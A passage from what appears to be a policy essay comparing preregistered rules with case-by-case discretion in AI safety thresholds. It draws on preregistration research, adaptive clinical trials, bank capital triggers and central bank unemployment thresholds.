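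The statistical power of monetary research will be much harder to match. Romer and Romer's 2004 study covered 28 years and more than 200 meetings, and their 2026 paper treats the roughly 65 meetings of the Powell years as too few for new causal estimates. An AI company makes only a few major releases a year, and both the models and the safeguards change between them. Companies could pool their records, but only if they made their forecasts in the same units.

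Central bankers also have one main instrument, measured in percentage points, and one inflation target, measured by official statisticians. AI safeguards range from identity checks to filters and security against theft, and they have no common unit. McKay and Wolf's method would be hard to apply to them because it assumes that effects grow in proportion to the size of a policy change, while a developer who trims a model to stay just under a threshold is responding to a sudden jump in obligations. Federal Reserve staff have a long record of accurate forecasts, so evaluators can trust those forecasts as a summary of what officials knew. AI companies have no comparable record of forecasting harm, and they will struggle to build one until they and outside evaluators agree on which incidents to count.

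## Preregistration: what happened when researchers had to state their tests first

A company can make almost any safeguard look effective if it chooses which incidents to count after they happen. Scientists have long had the same freedom with their own data. Preregistration removes some of that freedom by putting a dated plan on record first. It is a policy fixed in advance for analysing evidence rather than for handling cases. Medicine and economics have used it long enough for researchers to study its effects.

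### How choosing afterwards creates findings

Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, imagines a dishonest researcher who can choose among 100 outcomes of a treatment that does nothing. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. About five of the 100 outcomes will look significant by luck, and about half of those will point in the direction the researcher wants. If the researcher reports only the favorable ones, the treatment will seem to work.

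Far fewer than 100 outcomes are enough. With k independent tests of a useless treatment, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^k

which comes to 23 percent for five tests, 40 percent for ten and 64 percent for twenty.

Honest researchers can make the same mistake without noticing. They have to decide what to do with a person whose recorded height is 20 metres, which other variables to adjust for and which kind of regression to run. They often know how each choice will affect the result. Olken points out that a well-meaning researcher may conclude that the version of the analysis with the smallest standard errors fits the data best. That version is also the most likely to produce a statistically significant result.

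A company that tests its own AI model for danger has the same freedom, but it usually has an interest in finding nothing. Suppose a hacking test has five reasonable versions, each of which detects a dangerous model 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. A company that names one version beforehand will miss the danger 20 percent of the time. If it runs all five and reports whichever it likes, at least one will miss the danger 67 percent of the time, and the company can report that one.

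If the company can also pick the cutoff after the test, every model can pass. A model that completes an attack in 3 of 10 attempts fails if the cutoff is 2, but passes if the company decides that a dangerous model would have completed 5. The company may sincerely believe this, since it may never have thought about what 3 out of 10 would mean until it saw the result.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

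The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, funds large trials of treatments for heart disease. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 of its trials of drugs and dietary supplements. Researchers published 30 of these before 2000 without registering them first, and 17 of the 30 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the result meant to decide whether the treatment works. They registered all 25 later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that requires researchers to name their primary outcome, and only 2 of those (8 percent) showed a benefit.

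The later trials provide the best evidence that registration contributed to the drop in reported success. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their primary one. If the researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main one, about half the trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier articles had not specified a primary outcome.

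A before-and-after comparison can't settle whether registration caused the drop, because anything else that changed around 2000 might also have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin could discount some explanations. For example, about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later treatments did not face tougher comparisons in that respect. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for any new treatment to add, and the institute had become much more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal conclusions.

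Their list of trials gives further reasons for caution. By a rough count, 10 of the 17 early successes were on indirect measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. Only four of the later trials had a primary outcome of that kind. This can't be the whole explanation, because among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, about 7 of 14 early ones succeeded, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

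Another problem is that 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when the law creating the registry was passed. Researchers must have registered those trials when they were already under way. Registration could have stopped them from switching to a better-looking outcome at the end, but it couldn't have influenced how they designed the trials.

### Registration with and without a plan

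Economists adopted registration later and more loosely. The American Economic Association's registry requires only an outline of a trial. Researchers can add a pre-analysis plan, which specifies the hypotheses they will test and how, but about half do not. This lets researchers compare trials that have only an outline with trials that also have a detailed plan.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles about randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted an article as preregistered if the researchers had registered the trial before it ended. 83 articles met that definition, but only 29 had a trial registered before it began. Of the 83, 44 had a pre-analysis plan.

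Brodeur and colleagues looked for bunching just above the threshold for statistical significance. A result is significant at the 5 percent level if the estimate divided by its standard error is above 1.96. If researchers adjust their analyses until they pass 1.96, or journals reject results below it, results will bunch just above it, much as Israeli schools bunched just above 40 pupils.

Registration alone made no visible difference. Results near the threshold for statistical significance were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant in registered trials, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that a significant result made publication 1.65 times as likely for registered trials and 1.67 times as likely for unregistered ones.

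Registered trials with a pre-analysis plan showed less sign of bias toward significant results than registered trials without one. The share of their borderline results that fell on the significant side was about 10 percentage points lower. A significant result made publication 1.38 times as likely for trials with a plan, compared with 2.09 times for trials without one.

This finding is weaker than it looks. The difference in bunching disappeared at the looser 10 percent level of significance, and trials with plans did not do significantly better than unregistered trials. Researchers chose whether to write a plan, so those who did may have been more careful from the start. Brodeur and colleagues did not preregister this part of their analysis and describe it as exploratory. They also warn that the benefit might not last if journals required plans.

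Registration alone achieved little, for two reasons. About a third of the estimates in registered articles were for outcomes the registration had not mentioned, and eight articles contained no registered outcomes at all. Many registrations were also vague. Some named "health outcomes", for instance, instead of the number of cardiac arrests.

Researchers with vague registrations even appeared to follow them more often. In their articles, 74 percent of the estimates matched a registered outcome, compared with 68 percent for researchers with specific registrations, probably because almost anything fits a description such as "female empowerment". Similarly, an evaluator who only counted broken promises would rank a company with a vaguely worded capability threshold above one that had committed to a number.

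Precise descriptions of outcomes did not clearly reduce the bunching of results at the 5 percent significance threshold, however, so the evidence that detail helps comes mainly from full plans. Other evidence from medicine is also mixed. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, who found no sign that medical journals' registration requirements changed the pattern of results near the threshold. They also cite Oostrom, who found that such requirements reduced drug trials' bias towards the sponsor's product.

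### Switched outcomes

Even a detailed registration may have little effect if nobody compares it with the published article. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they listed the outcomes the researchers had specified beforehand and searched the article and its appendices for them.

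In 58 of the 67 trials, the article contained undisclosed changes to the original outcomes. Researchers correctly reported 76 percent of their primary outcomes and 55 percent of their secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted any openly declared change as correct reporting, so most of these researchers could have complied by adding a few sentences.

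An undeclared change doesn't prove that the researchers were hiding a bad result, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes affected each trial's conclusions. But they cite an earlier review of eight studies on this question, in which switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

All five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting standard that the articles had breached. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of them, but took an average of 150 days. Some editors defended the changes, and those at one journal suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

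Registration made it possible to check whether researchers had kept to their plans, since nobody could have found the switched outcomes without dated records. But checking each trial took between one and seven hours, and the journals that could have corrected the articles often refused. If an AI company changes a test after publishing its threshold, outsiders will notice only if someone has time to compare the original document with the later one. They will also need to be able to report the change somewhere the company doesn't control.

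Some journals now use a stricter arrangement, the registered report. Before the researchers run the study, reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish, so the researchers have less to gain from a significant result. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that registered reports contain more findings that go against the researchers' hypothesis. In AI testing, the nearest equivalent would be for an outside reviewer to approve the test, and for the consequences of each possible result to be settled, before the company runs it.

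### The case for flexibility

Olken also describes the drawbacks of plans. Suppose an article has one main table and ten follow-up tables. If each table can come out positive, negative or zero, and each table's question depends on the previous answer, a complete plan would have to cover 3^10 = 59,049 possible regressions. Many early plans in economics ran to more than 50 pages, and the resulting articles had to report results that no longer mattered.

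Researchers can't anticipate everything that might go wrong when they write a plan. During a trial of scholarships in Kenya, lightning struck a school, some residents connected this with the organisation running the programme, and several schools withdrew. The researchers had a good reason to leave those schools out of some analyses, but they couldn't reasonably have included it in a plan beforehand.

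The larger drawback is that researchers may have to ignore results they did not expect. Olken repeats a joke by the economist William Easterly, in which Columbus registers "reach the Indies" as the outcome of his voyage. Evaluators find that sailing west has no effect on reaching the Indies, and his funding ends. In principle, researchers should treat an unexpected result as a hypothesis and test it in a new trial. But social scientists seldom have the money for one, so the first result may be the only evidence anyone gets. As a compromise, researchers can fix one primary outcome in advance, explore everything else freely and tell readers which tests they planned.

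Plans are also less valuable when someone else can easily repeat the study, as Coffman and Niederle argue in *Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible*. This objection is stronger for AI than for medicine, because another team can rerun a hacking test in days, whereas a heart trial takes years. But that team needs access to the same version of the model, and a company that wants to release a model next week won't wait for several teams to rerun the test and debate the results.

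Researchers can keep some flexibility without being able to pick their results. Olken recommends writing the analysis code and trying it on the real data with the treatment labels hidden. Researchers can then find faulty measurements and decide how to handle extreme values without knowing which choice will favor their hypothesis. AI testers could do something similar by trying a new test on an older model, fixing whatever breaks, and only then setting the cutoff for the new model.

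### Adaptation written in advance

Medical trials can last for years, and researchers don't want to keep giving patients a placebo once a drug has clearly worked, so they check the results along the way. Each check is another chance for a useless drug to look effective by luck. If researchers check five times at even intervals and stop as soon as the result is significant at the 5 percent level, a useless drug will appear to work about 14 percent of the time. The rate would be 23 percent for five tests on separate groups of patients, but it is lower here because each check includes the patients from the earlier ones.

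A stopping boundary solves this by setting a stricter standard for each look before the trial starts. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same standard every time. With five looks, researchers can stop only if a useless drug would produce a result at least as strong as theirs less than about 1.6 percent of the time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is extremely strict at first and relaxes later. Its threshold is about 0.0005 percent at the first look, 0.13 percent at the second and 4.1 percent at the last. Either way, a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work at one or more of the five looks.

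Researchers can also plan other changes, such as enlarging a trial or dropping one of two doses. The International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, endorsed a draft guideline on such trials in June 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration published it for comment as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The draft defines an adaptive trial as one whose possible changes are written into the protocol before the trial starts. Researchers have to state when and how many times they will look at the data, what they might change, the rule they expect to follow and the statistical methods they will use.

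The draft also explains why ordinary statistics are not enough for these trials. If researchers change the size of a trial because of early results but analyse it as if they had not, they can more than double the rate of false positives. Stopping early for success also tends to exaggerate a drug's benefit, because researchers are most likely to stop when the results happen to be extreme.

The draft allows researchers to depart from the rule in some cases. Suppose a trial is due to continue with whichever of two doses works better. Halfway through, both work about equally well, but the higher dose raises an unexpected safety concern. The draft generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid if researchers depart from their expected rule for a reason like this. Planning for departures sacrifices less than an escape clause does, because the trial can still answer its original question.

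Drug companies supported the draft ICH E20 guideline overall but objected to having to justify choosing an adaptive design. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports their complaint that this would take more effort than justifying an ordinary trial. The council did not finalize the guideline at its June 2026 meeting.

### What a preregistered capability threshold would contain

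By Olken's practical test, a plan is precise enough if two programmers who receive it separately can prepare the data without asking questions and get the same answer. By the same standard, two teams that receive the same capability threshold and AI model should reach the same verdict. The table applies this standard to the 32-step network attack. The cutoff and token budget follow the proposal by Anterola and colleagues, and the other details are invented.

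| What the company fixes | Example | What it could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version it plans to release | Test an earlier, weaker version |
| Test | The 32-step attack | Run several tests and report the most reassuring |
| Tools and effort | Standard hacking software, 10 attempts, 100 million tokens for each | Stop trying while the score is low |
| Cutoff | One full completion | Decide afterwards that one success was a fluke |
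| Failed runs | Repeat any attempt that a software fault interrupts | Discard inconvenient attempts as faulty |
| Consequence | Approved users only, from the first day of release | Announce a milder safeguard |
| Checker | An outside body that holds the dated plan and all the logs | Grade its own work |

The number of attempts matters as much as the cutoff. If a model has a 5 percent chance of completing the attack on each attempt, it has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. A threshold of "one full completion" could therefore be strict or lenient depending on the number of attempts, which the company might not have published.

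Testers could also borrow planned adaptation. They might start with 10 million tokens per attempt and go up to 100 million only if the model gets at least halfway through the attack. This would save money on weak models. If the plan includes this rule, testers can't use the token limit as an excuse to stop when they like the result.

Some of these details could help attackers, so the company might keep the plan private at first, as the economists' registry allows.

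Some dangers call for a trial with people rather than a test of the model alone. Karnofsky's comparison of novices with and without access to a model is one example. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for such trials. It warns that researchers have many hidden choices, including the prompts, the model's settings and how they process the data. The developer may also update the model during the trial, so researchers should use a fixed version. For the strongest claims, the paper calls for an outside party to confirm that the registration was complete and dated before data collection began. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes these trials more reliable.

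The same proposal points out that capability thresholds often don't specify whether people in the comparison group already have help from AI. This can change the result, because a new model might help novices much more than a search engine does but only slightly more than last year's model. A company that chooses the comparison group after the test can pick whichever one gives the result it wants.

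One of the guidelines could be risky for tests of whether a model is dangerous. Under it, researchers would treat a new finding about AI's effects as established only if chance would produce such a result less than 0.5 percent of the time, instead of the usual 5 percent. This stricter standard is sensible if the main worry is false alarms, but it makes a company more likely to overlook a dangerous model.

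Suppose 10 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task without the model and 12 of 50 with it. The increase is 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −12 to +20. The company will add no safeguards if its rule requires them only when a trial finds a significant increase, but it will add them if its rule requires them unless the trial rules out an increase of 10 points. Because the same data can lead to either decision, the company has to specify in its plan which rule applies.

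The second rule requires a larger, more expensive trial. Even if a fifth of each group completed the task, the company would need more than 120 people per group to rule out an increase of 10 percentage points. But this rule gives the company a reason to run a large trial, whereas under the first rule a small, inconclusive one is enough to avoid the safeguards. Inconclusive results are common in this area, as Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests show, so a threshold that covers only clear passes and failures leaves many of the hardest decisions to judgement.

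## What a fixed rule costs when conditions change

A company that writes a threshold this year will apply it next year to an AI model it has never seen, perhaps after attackers have changed their methods. An official who decides when the model arrives can take such changes into account, but may be too lenient, for instance because developers lobby for lighter safeguards. We can compare these two drawbacks using a small mathematical model.

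### Unforeseen conditions and bias

Suppose a regulator has to choose how strict the safeguards on an AI model should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The best choice, θ, depends on conditions that nobody knows when the regulator writes its rule. The loss is the square of the distance between the actual choice and the best one, so an error of two steps costs four times as much as an error of one. If the rule fixes strictness at the average of θ, the expected loss is the variance of θ:

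loss under a fixed rule = σ²

An official who waits can see θ, but always misses it by the same amount, b:

loss under discretion = b²

If the best strictness is equally likely to be 3 or 7, its average is 5 and its standard deviation is 2. A rule that fixes strictness at 5 is always two steps off, for a loss of 4 when loss is the square of the error. An official who is always one step too lenient chooses 2 or 6, for a loss of 1, so discretion is better. If the best strictness is instead 4 or 6 and the official is two steps too lenient, the loss is 1 under the rule and 4 under discretion, so the rule is better.

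Most rules also respond somewhat to conditions. Suppose a test score predicts part of θ, so that θ = s + u, where s is the predicted part and u is the rest. A rule that sets strictness equal to s has an expected loss equal to the variance of u. In the first example, the variance of θ is 4. If the test accounts for three-quarters of that variance, the expected loss falls to 1, the same as under the official. If it accounts for 90 percent, the expected loss is 0.4, lower than under the official.

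Changing conditions count against a fixed rule only when the rule doesn't cover the change. The speed of AI progress is therefore a weak objection unless the critic can name such a change. For example, a rule that requires stronger safeguards as models score higher on a hacking test already covers models that get better at hacking. It doesn't cover a danger that the test never measures, and it will work badly if developers learn to lower the score without making the model safer.

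The comparison favors the official, who sees θ perfectly. Real officials also make mistakes that differ from case to case, and the variance of those mistakes adds to b².

### Good intentions and time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a policymaker who wants what society wants, and makes the best decision each time, can still produce a worse result than one who follows a rule. One of its examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If people knew the government would never build dams there, nobody would move in. But they know that once the houses exist, it will be sensible to protect them, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the policymaker will later have good reason to abandon the plan that was best beforehand.

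A government could face the same problem with AI. Suppose it says it will ban any model released without adequate safeguards. A developer releases one anyway, and within months hospitals depend on it. A ban would now harm patients, so the government allows the model to stay in use. A developer who foresees this has little reason to pay for the safeguards.

Kydland and Prescott's best-known application is to inflation. In a simple version with invented numbers, unemployment is 5 percent when inflation is what people expected, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point. The central bank wants both to be low, and its loss is the sum of their squares. If people expect no inflation, the bank does best to create 2.5 percent, which reduces unemployment to 2.5 percent. But people can work this out, so they come to expect 2.5 percent and ask for higher wages. The bank then does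 best with 3.75 percent. This continues until inflation is 5 percent and the bank no longer gains by raising it. People now expect that inflation, so unemployment is back at 5 percent. A bank that could not create surprises would have had the same unemployment with no inflation. Economists call the extra 5 points of inflation the inflation bias, and it corresponds to b in the small model.

In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), Barro and Gordon explain that a central bank can't keep surprising people once they understand its incentives. They also consider whether the bank's concern for its reputation could replace a formal rule. In their model, this concern can hold the bank to some rules, but generally not to the ideal one, so they describe the result as a weighted average of the outcomes under discretion and under the ideal rule.

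Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that kept adjusting an investment tax credit as firms changed their behaviour in response. In one simulation the first two adjustments steadied the economy, so an evaluator who reported at that point would have recommended continuing. Later adjustments made the economy less stable, and it ended up further from the government's goals than if the credit had never changed.

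They preferred simple rules because the public can see at once when an official has broken one. This makes compliance easier to check, but it doesn't help an evaluator find out what the policy achieved. A simple rule will also usually account for less of the variation in θ.

### Judgement within limits

Policymakers can also set a limit and let officials choose freely on one side of it. In the first example, where the best strictness is 3 or 7, suppose the rule sets only a minimum of 3. When 3 is best, the lenient official wants 2 but has to choose 3. When 7 is best, the official chooses 6 as before. The average loss is 0.5, compared with 1 under free discretion and 4 under the fixed rule. In the second example, where the official is two steps too lenient, the best minimum is 5. The official would prefer 2 or 4, so always has to choose 5 and has no discretion left.

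Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, reach a similar result for a central bank that knows things about the economy that the public doesn't. They show that the best arrangement is to cap inflation and let the bank choose any rate below the cap. As the temptation to create surprise inflation grows relative to the importance of the bank's private knowledge, the best cap tightens until the bank has no discretion.

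Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study people who want to save but expect to be tempted to spend. Their solution includes a minimum level of saving, and under some conditions that minimum is enough by itself. They explain that people with the strongest urge to spend would spend more than their earlier selves could approve of in any circumstances, so capping their spending at some level sacrifices no useful flexibility. The same reasoning can support spending caps for governments. Halac and Yared extend it to governments whose economic shocks persist from one year to the next, and note that a fiscal constitution can't spell out what to do about every shock.

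Outsiders can easily check a limit of this kind because they don't need to know what the official knew. If many decisions fall exactly on the minimum, evaluators also learn that officials wanted to go lower, just as bunching shows that companies want to avoid an audit. But officials may not record why they chose 6 instead of 8, so for decisions above the minimum, the action question is as hard as under full discretion.

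### When a rule is worth writing

Someone also has to work out what a rule should say. Lawyers contrast rules, such as a speed limit of 50, with standards, such as a duty to drive safely, whose content a court settles afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply (Kaplow, 1992, *Rules Versus Standards*), so which is cheaper depends on the number of cases. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 per case to apply. The standard is cheaper for fewer than 30 cases, and the rule is cheaper for more than 30. An AI company's few major releases a year may therefore not justify a detailed rule, but its thousands of decisions about which customers get access probably do.

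Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how simple it is. Simplicity is the source of the common complaint that rules are crude, covering cases they shouldn't or missing cases they should. Lawmakers can write a complicated rule in advance, and a court can apply a standard crudely afterwards. For AI, a threshold that uses five tests is still a policy fixed in advance, though it takes more work to write than one based on training computation alone.

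### Adding the value of learning

In the models of inflation and saving, everyone already knows how variable conditions are and how biased the decision-maker is, but AI regulators know neither. Regulators can improve a policy over time if it produces better evidence, and this can change which policy is best.

Suppose the best strictness is 3 or 7, as in the first example, but then stays the same for years. A rule that fixes strictness at 5 causes a loss of 4 in the first year. If an evaluator then discovers that the right number is 7 and the regulator corrects the rule, there is no further loss. The official who is one step too lenient causes a loss of 1 every year, as long as nobody discovers the bias. After three years, the total loss is 4 under the rule and 3 under the official. After five years, it is 4 and 5, so the rule causes less total loss even in a case where discretion seemed clearly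 better.

This advantage disappears if the best strictness changes every year, because last year's correction is then useless. It also disappears if officials keep good notes, since evaluators could then find and correct the officials' bias too. And the evaluator has to discover that the right strictness is 7, which is hard when every model has been held to a strictness of 5. The regulator would need variation in strictness, such as from a lottery or a staggered start.

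Regulators can also learn under a standard. In Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, companies act before the regulator decides what to require, and the regulator infers their compliance costs from what they do. This is most useful when those costs are very uncertain and companies can cheaply change course. But a company that is large relative to its market will choose its early behaviour to influence the requirement. A few large developers dominate frontier AI, so a regulator that watches them before deciding what to require should expect some of their behaviour to be intended to influence that decision.

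### Bank capital since 1991

US bank regulators have followed a precommitted policy for more than thirty years, and it often acts too late. A 1991 law, known as prompt corrective action, requires them to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurance fund have to. Congress passed the law after a banking crisis in which regulators had used their discretion to let troubled banks keep operating. In terms of the small model, Congress had concluded that b was large.

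At first the policy appeared to work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Deposit Insurance* (2007) that regulators had used the triggers appropriately in the cases it reviewed. But banks had been healthy since the law passed, so the triggers had not been severely tested before the financial crisis began later that year.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Board found that 489 of 8,494 insured banks had fallen below the minimum capital level between January 2006 and March 2010. In the sample they checked, regulators had generally done what the law required, but 291 of the 489 banks still failed. Preliminary figures suggested that losses as a share of the failed banks' assets were higher than in the crisis that had led to the law.

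Compliance was therefore good but the results were poor, and the reviewers could explain why. A bank usually loses money on bad loans some time after making them, and reports the loss later still. Some banks also delayed admitting that their loans had lost value, which kept their reported capital up for longer. By the time capital fell below the cutoff, regulators had few options left.

The effect of the triggers themselves is less clear. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. Relative to assets, these losses were similar to those from banks that failed without going through the process. This is weak evidence about whether the required action helped, because the two groups may have failed for different reasons and both leave out the survivors. The 198 banks that fell below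 the minimum and did not fail may include some that the triggers saved. Nobody can compare them with similar banks that regulators left alone, because the law required action against every bank below the minimum.

Because the trigger was written down, reviewers could still test alternatives to it. GAO went back to the data and found that measures of asset quality and liquidity (how easily a bank can raise cash) helped predict which banks would fail, including some that failed before the capital trigger took effect. An evaluator can apply a numerical rule to old data and find the date when it would have required action. This test shows whether the signal was available in time, but not how banks would have behaved under a different trigger.

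Regulators could have acted earlier at their own discretion, but in the same crisis they often acted late. More than 80 percent of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average. GAO found that regulators responded inconsistently. In many cases they took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days before the trigger applied or the bank failed. The inspectors general were less critical. In their sample, regulators had usually imposed formal measures before capital ran short, though only after the bank's finances had begun to decline. Another part of the 1991 law allowed regulators to act on bad management before a bank lost money, but most of them rarely used it.

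Reviewers could criticize both the trigger and the regulators because bank regulators keep detailed files. Their criticism of the trigger was more specific, since they identified which variable was wrong and suggested replacements. They said the regulators should have acted sooner, but cited no date on which the regulators had broken a commitment.

Identifying the specific problem did not lead regulators to fix it. GAO and others had warned since the 1990s that capital was a late signal. After the 2011 report, the regulators discussed other triggers in January 2013 and raised the capital cutoffs that year, but they added no triggers based on anything other than capital. The calculation in which a rule overtook discretion after five years assumed that someone would correct the rule after the first year.

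### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 without ever meeting the capital trigger, costing the insurance fund an estimated $20 billion. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, but the capital rules allowed it to leave most of those losses out of its reported capital. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023), examiners gave its capital the second-best of five ratings every year from 2018 to 2022. The bank's assets grew by 198 percent between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent for similar banks, and it relied heavily on large uninsured deposits that customers could withdraw quickly.

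Supervisors had noticed some of the danger. GAO gives the following sequence:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Noted that the bank's funding was concentrated and could be volatile at short notice |
| August 2021 | Found "foundational shortcomings" in its planning for a shortage of cash |
| May 2022 | Found its risk management below expectations, and gave it seven more months to fix an earlier problem |
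| June 2022 | Lowered its overall rating from 2 to 3 |
| August 2022 | Announced that they would begin an informal enforcement action |
| March 2023 | Had still not completed the action when the bank failed |

The Federal Reserve Board's own review (2023) concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and did not do enough about those they found. The review attributed this partly to a change in supervisory practice that meant "increasing the burden of proof on supervisors" (quoted by JD Supra) and made them reluctant to escalate problems. This reluctance biased their decisions towards leniency.

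It is easy to describe how the trigger failed. The bank's capital was rated satisfactory, so the trigger required no action, and the bank collapsed. Judging the supervisors is harder, even with a dated record of what they knew. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a warning to enforcement often contained no measurable criteria. A reader of the table may think supervisors should have acted in August 2021, but can't show that their procedures required it.

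Signature Bank, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervised, failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider stronger action whenever a bank left a problem uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. GAO applied the new wording to Signature and found that examiners would have had to consider stronger action as early as 2019. But GAO couldn't tell whether they would have taken it, because the wording required them to consider such action but not to take it.

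Congress and the Federal Reserve have again been slow to respond. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted on GAO's proposal for triggers based on something other than capital. In August, the Federal Reserve told GAO that it was still evaluating its procedures.

These supervisors at least routinely had to give ratings and write letters. An AI company that decides case by case has no such routine unless it creates one. If it made an equally bad decision, outsiders might find only the release date and whatever explanation the company gave afterwards.

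### The Bank of England's 7 percent

On 7 August 2013 the Bank of England announced it did not intend to raise its interest rate above 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. Unemployment was then 7.8 percent, and the Bank's forecasts implied it would take about three years to fall that far. The Bank wanted households and companies to feel confident that borrowing would stay cheap.

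Unemployment fell much faster than that. By January 2014 the published rate was 7.1 percent, and on 12 February the Bank replaced the threshold with broader guidance about spare capacity in the economy. Unemployment dropped to 6.9 percent in the three months to February. The Bank did not raise its rate until November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3 percent.

The Bank had kept its word, since it had promised only not to raise the rate before unemployment fell to 7 percent, when it would reconsider. Unlike the Taylor rule, the threshold didn't specify an interest rate for any level of unemployment. The mistake was in the forecast, and outsiders could see how large it was and what had mainly caused it. The economy grew faster than the Bank had expected and output per worker didn't recover as it had hoped, so employers needed more staff. Inflation then stayed low even when unemployment was well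 below 7 percent, which showed that the threshold was a poor guide to when higher rates would be needed.

If the Bank had left its rate at 0.5 percent each month without setting a threshold, economists would still have noticed the error in its published forecasts, but they would not have known how much the rate decision depended on those forecasts. The threshold linked the two, and the Bank had to explain in public why it no longer wanted to rely on that link. Its new guidance was harder to check because nobody can observe spare capacity directly.

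The episode provides little evidence of how the promise affected the economy. Market interest rates rose in the weeks after the announcement, the opposite of what the Bank wanted. But good economic news was arriving at the same time and would have pushed them up anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the threshold.

### The Federal Reserve's 6.5 percent

The Federal Reserve had adopted a similar policy on 12 December 2012. It expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent, provided forecast inflation stayed at or below 2.5 percent and long-term inflation expectations remained stable. Unemployment was 7.7 percent at the time. The Fed had previously said it expected no rate increase before mid-2015, and it described the threshold as consistent with that date.

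In December 2013 the committee said it would probably wait to raise interest rates until well after unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. By January 2014 unemployment was already 6.6 percent, partly because many people had stopped looking for work and no longer counted as unemployed. On 19 March 2014 the committee dropped the 6.5 percent threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information. One member, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the new wording because he thought it weakened the commitment to bring inflation back up to 2 percent. Unemployment fell to 6.3 percent in April, but the committee did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent.

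The old date turned out to be a better guide than the threshold that replaced it. Anyone can see this because the committee published both and said the two were consistent. The discrepancy also helps locate the error. The committee was roughly right about when the economy would be ready for higher rates, but wrong about what unemployment would be by then.

The same committee then went 21 months without a numerical threshold, a period that shows roughly what record a bad discretionary decision would have left. Critics can use the data on jobs and prices to argue that it should have raised its rate in early 2015 or waited until 2016. But they can't identify which of the committee's expectations was wrong, because it had named no level of unemployment or inflation at which it would raise the rate.

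In both countries, policymakers abandoned a threshold when it was about to matter. An AI developer would be doing the same if it replaced a capability threshold just as a model approached it. The central banks had a good reason, because unemployment no longer measured what they cared about. A company could have an equally good reason, or it could just want to release the model. Outsiders can more easily tell which reason it had if the company wrote down beforehand what the threshold was supposed to indicate.

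### Escape clauses

The difficulty with an escape clause is to make it available in emergencies without inviting officials to use it whenever the rule is inconvenient.

Suppose a rule sets strictness at 7, which is best in nine years out of ten. In the tenth, a new disease appears and the best strictness is 2, because researchers urgently need a biology model that the rule keeps from them. An official free to decide each case would always set strictness two steps below the best level. If each year's loss is the square of the distance from the best level, the rule without an escape clause loses an average of 2.5 a year, compared with 4 under the official's discretion.

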